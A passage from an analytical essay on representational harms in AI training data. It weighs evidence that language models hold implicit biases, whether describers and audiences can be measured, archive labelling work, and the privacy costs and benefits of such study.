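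The link between associations and decisions is also less certain than it looks. Bai and colleagues calculated that each additional point of association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, but one point is the entire distance from evenly split associations to completely stereotypical ones. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so its first answer could have influenced its second.

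The decision results would support the premise even without the association scores. If a model repeatedly suggests white candidates for the better job, that is a problem even if no one knows what it associates with "black". The tasks were artificial and forced a choice between two people, so the results show that such bias is possible but not how often it affects real applicants.

#### Newer models

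*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method in medicine with ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's models. The models assigned words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to groups such as white and Black patients. All ten showed bias, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Stronger associations again predicted biased decisions. Models that reason step by step before answering did not do significantly better, although this finding comes from comparing two DeepSeek models.

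More recent results are less uniform. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on associations between gender and careers or science, with strong effects in some models and minimal or undetectable effects in others. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, whose strongest results were about race and class, but it does mean that researchers should test a model for bias rather than assume it.

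The wording of the test matters too. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for their attitudes towards Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people from many ethnic backgrounds. The researchers ran every prompt with and without the name of the variety, because earlier work had found more bias when prompts named it.

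#### Which relations the tests cover

All these tests vary the subject, the person or group a model is asked about. They don't show whether a model has learned to speak from a particular position or to a particular audience. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) provide evidence about the speaker's position in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" and examined the completions. Nearly all the base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or please users, clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others. So did some of the models with such training.

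"We" refers to different groups depending on the speaker, so a model that completes "We are" more warmly than "They are" has learned something about how people talk from inside and outside a group. The studies in which models wrote as outsiders support the same conclusion, and the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues show that a user's way of writing can change a model's judgements. But none of these studies traced the behaviour to particular training documents, so the claim that the models learned it from who wrote the descriptions in their data, and for whom, is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

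### Premise 3: the relations can be measured

#### Guessing from the text

Dinan and colleagues label their three gender questions *about* (the subject), *to* (the audience) and *as* (the describer). Their joint classifier scored 63% for the subject, 78% for the audience and 72% for the describer. They report an average of 67%, but these three scores average 71%.

Those scores come from the rewritten test sentences. On ordinary dialogue, the classifier was right 54–60% of the time about the addressee and 55–59% about the speaker. It did better on restaurant reviewers, at about 70%, but the labels used to score it there came from another classifier. The gender of a Wikipedia biography's subject was much easier to predict. A version trained only on Wikipedia chose correctly among masculine, feminine and neutral 82% of the time, and still did so 73% of the time after the researchers removed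 names and gendered words such as "her".

One might hope that errors about individual texts would cancel out over a whole collection. They can, but only if the researcher knows how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose it identifies women and men correctly at the same rate, *r*, and labels a share *o* of a collection as written by women. The estimated true share is

(*o* − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1)

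If *o* is 54% and *r* is 58%, women wrote 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%, of the collection. If *r* is instead 55%, the share is 90%, and if it is 60%, the share is 70%. A classifier's accuracy can easily change by a few points from one kind of text to another, so a classifier this close to guessing gives almost useless estimates.

Comparisons are open to a related mistake. Dinan and colleagues ran their classifier on comments that other people had labelled safe or offensive. Among the comments to which it assigned a gender, it classified the speaker as male in 65% of the offensive ones and 42% of the safe ones, and the subject as male in 71% of the offensive ones and 81% of the safe ones. This could mean that men write a larger share of the offensive comments and that a larger share of those comments are about women. It could also mean that the classifier associates swearing with male speakers.

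#### Recording instead of guessing

Recording who made the data is usually better than guessing afterwards. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for this purpose in 2018. A data statement describes the people who wrote or spoke the text, the people who labelled it, and the situation in which it was written or spoken, including the intended audience. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in the same year. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, and whether the people in it knew about the collection and agreed to it.

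Both work well for a few thousand interviews that one team recorded. They are harder to complete for a crawl of the web, because the developers don't know who the writers were. One statement for a whole collection also doesn't show which of two articles about the islands was for tourists. To keep that information, the developers would need to attach a record to each document, or at least to each source.

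*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) suggests a way to examine large collections that lack such records. The framework covers who is in the data, what is in it, and how the two are associated. "Who" includes signs of people, such as faces, pronouns and dialect. "What" includes topics, sexual content and provenance, such as the countries and dates of web pages. For each analysis, the framework lists the effort involved, the word lists or classifiers needed, and whether the analysis uses the data directly or relies on a classifier's predictions. Analyses of non-English or non-Western data are likely to take more effort, because existing tools work best on English and Western data.

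For example, Díaz and colleagues studied how C4, the web collection that Google cleaned with a blocklist, portrays older people. The words most associated with terms for old age included "dementia" and "degeneration", and the associated topics included medical conditions, assisted living and skin care. This is a useful finding about people the text identifies as old, but it misses older people whose age the text never mentions. The framework's three questions also leave out the intended audience, although a page's source may give a hint.

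#### Labelling context in an archive

Havens and colleagues tried to detect subtler faults in 11,888 catalogue descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archives. Five trained coders labelled the descriptions for "stereotype", a reductive or derogatory expectation about someone, and "omission", leaving out a person's identity or contribution. For example, the description of a group portrait omits a woman's identity when it names Laurencin, Apollinaire and Picasso, then adds "his mistress". The team then trained classifiers to predict the labels. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

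| Comparison | Omission | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with each other | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Coders with the combined labels | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Best classifier with the combined labels | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The classifiers matched the combined labels much better than the coders matched each other. But over 99% of the labels that individual coders applied also appear in the combined set, which suggests that the set kept nearly everything any of them had marked. A classifier could therefore score well by predicting what at least one of these five people was likely to object to, so the result doesn't show that classifiers recognize omission better than people do.

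Ten archivists, curators and other staff then reviewed the results in a workshop and found a bias in the labels. The coders had marked job titles as occupations but not "housekeeping", so they had repeated the habit of not counting women's work at home. The staff also worried that someone might use the labels to delete gendered words. In many records, "Mrs" and a surname are the only remaining information about a woman's identity, and one participant described how such a record had led to the discovery that a wife's money had paid for a couple's art collection. Some saw the classifiers as a way to choose which descriptions a person should reread first, but the group also had doubts about them.

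#### Whether current models would do better

Havens and colleagues avoided pretrained language models because they couldn't have separated the catalogue's biases from those a model had learned elsewhere. They leave the comparison with pretrained models to future work, so their scores are a starting point, not an estimate of what the models of 2026 can do.

Evidence from similar tasks is mixed. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own biased answers, it largely failed to see a problem. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a similar word-association exchange in which ChatGPT was asked whether it could be wrong and immediately pointed out the bias. Finding a fault after a hint that there may be one is easier than reading thousands of catalogue entries and noticing the few that are faulty.

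A strong current model would probably beat the Edinburgh classifiers at finding omissions. It could detect that a description leaves out the name of Picasso's mistress, or that an entry describes a doctor's husband in less detail than her children. But it couldn't identify the author of an unsigned description, and a better score might show only that it was better at predicting the labels five coders chose. A fairer test would use descriptions whose authors, dates and intended readers are on record, withhold those facts from the model, and check whether it can infer them.

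The premise is therefore strongest for subjects, because researchers can count them fairly accurately when the text or picture shows who they are. For describers and audiences, it holds where someone has kept records, but current classifiers are a poor substitute for missing records.

### Premise 4: the benefit is worth the cost

#### More urgent material

A team with one month to check a new image collection should look for child abuse images before it studies captions, whatever research finds about subtle portrayal. But this priority determines only the first step. Developers already have tools for finding known abuse images, nudity and slurs, so they usually need to decide what to do next. Another round of filtering may remove mostly harmless text, as the 2026 audit of filters and guardrails suggests, while nobody has yet checked how the collection portrays the people its model will serve.

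Some portrayals also have serious consequences without being explicit. A model that associates poor patients with the word "non-compliant" could affect how a nurse treats one of them, and no filter for abusive language would remove it.

#### Disagreement about norms

The archivists' work shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a fault. One collection contained the words of a person who called themselves a "Highland traveler". A present-day member of that community asked the archive to change the term to "Gypsy Roma Traveler", because people now consider the older one derogatory. The archivist asked whether the wishes of the community today or those of the person who had used the term should count. Another participant said that trans people in the past used terms for themselves that are now offensive, and that deleting those terms would remove part of trans history.

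The group agreed that the best solution was to include as many of the terms as possible and explain them, though they disliked how clumsy this could be. They also wanted catalogues to keep the date and earlier versions of each description. The same practice suits training data fairly well, because a developer can keep an old text with its date and source without deciding whether its language is acceptable, but it doesn't help much when the model has to choose a word for a user.

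However, raters also disagree about what is offensive, so disagreement is not unique to studying context. A blocklist makes this disagreement harder to see because one person settled it when they wrote the list. Documenting whose judgement a label represents takes little work compared with settling the dispute.

#### Privacy

To find out who wrote a text, researchers may have to collect information its author chose not to give. Dinan and colleagues place their classifier of speakers in a long tradition of author attribution, which has been used to settle authorship disputes and in forensic investigations. Some methods in this tradition look for a stylistic fingerprint that identifies one person. A gay teenager who posts anonymously has good reason to fear software that infers sexuality from writing style.

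A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this problem, because inaccurate classifiers assign people identities they don't have and accurate ones expose identities they wanted to hide. Even if a researcher needs only the total for a collection, somebody could keep the individual labels or run the same classifier on other texts.

Researchers can avoid most of the risk by recording where texts came from instead of inferring people's identities. Readers can learn a good deal about who wrote a description, and for whom, from a label such as "From the islanders' own newspaper, 1998", which doesn't profile anyone. Researchers can also use what writers have chosen to say about themselves, or pay members of a group to contribute new material. These methods leave out people who prefer to say nothing, so the sample may not resemble the group as a whole, but for most purposes that is better than labelling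 everyone.

#### Whether subtle portrayals change readers' beliefs

Much of the case for studying portrayals assumes that people come to believe what they repeatedly see, but there is little direct evidence for this. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested it with gender stereotypes in image search in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They randomly assigned participants to see errors that reinforced a stereotype, errors that went against one, or neutral errors. The errors that reinforced a stereotype felt more harmful, especially to women, but hardly changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Some errors that went against a stereotype felt worse to men, possibly because they seemed to threaten their masculinity.

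The study led by Douglas Guilbeault that compared gender associations in online pictures and text did find a change in beliefs. In its experiment, people who searched Google for pictures of occupations afterwards held more gender-biased beliefs about those occupations than people who searched for written descriptions. This comparison doesn't show how much either medium changes beliefs compared with seeing neither.

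An experiment lasting a few minutes may also be too short to detect an effect. Someone might change their mind about islanders after reading condescending articles for forty years, even if a single article made no difference. This is plausible, but finding no effect in a short experiment isn't evidence of an effect over decades. Only long-term studies could show that, and they would have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of everything else people learned from.

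Corvi and colleagues' definition would avoid the problem, because it counts a hierarchy as entrenched when a system repeats the stereotype, whatever readers then believe. But a developer with a limited budget needs to find out by observation whether repeating the stereotype entrenches the hierarchy, and the definition assumes that it does. Corvi and colleagues themselves say that an effect such as people taking less part in public life can't be measured from a system's outputs alone and probably requires studies of human behaviour over time.

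Two other reasons for studying portrayals don't depend on readers' beliefs. First, people mind being demeaned, as the experiment by Wang and colleagues found. Second, models increasingly make or influence decisions. If a model ranks an islander's job application lower because of what it learned from travel articles, she can lose the job even if the articles never persuaded a human reader.

Whether the benefits justify the effort and risk therefore depends on the measure. Keeping each document's address and date takes little effort and lets other researchers investigate later. Comparing how a model treats different groups is worth the effort if the model will rank applicants or advise nurses. Reading thousands of descriptions by hand makes sense for an archive that will correct them, but rarely for a web crawl. Inferring the identity of every author on the web would be expensive, inaccurate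 and dangerous, and the likely benefits are far too small to justify it.

### The argument after the objections

All four premises survive in some form, but three of them need to be weaker or narrower than they were at the start:

1. Many representational harms depend on who describes whom and for whom, though some material is harmful in every setting. This premise survives almost unchanged.
2. Some models show biases that tests for open prejudice miss. The evidence is good for how models treat the people they describe or judge, and weaker for the claim that they learned these biases from the describers and audiences of their training data. It varies from model to model.
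3. Researchers can measure external relations where there are records or where the subject is visible. They mostly can't recover an unknown author or audience from the text.
4. The work is worth its cost when the result could change a decision about the data or the model, and when it doesn't require guessing people's identities.

These premises support adding to the work on abuse images and threats, not moving effort away from it. The first addition would be better records, because measurements of describers and audiences depend on them and developers can't easily recreate them once they have discarded the originals.
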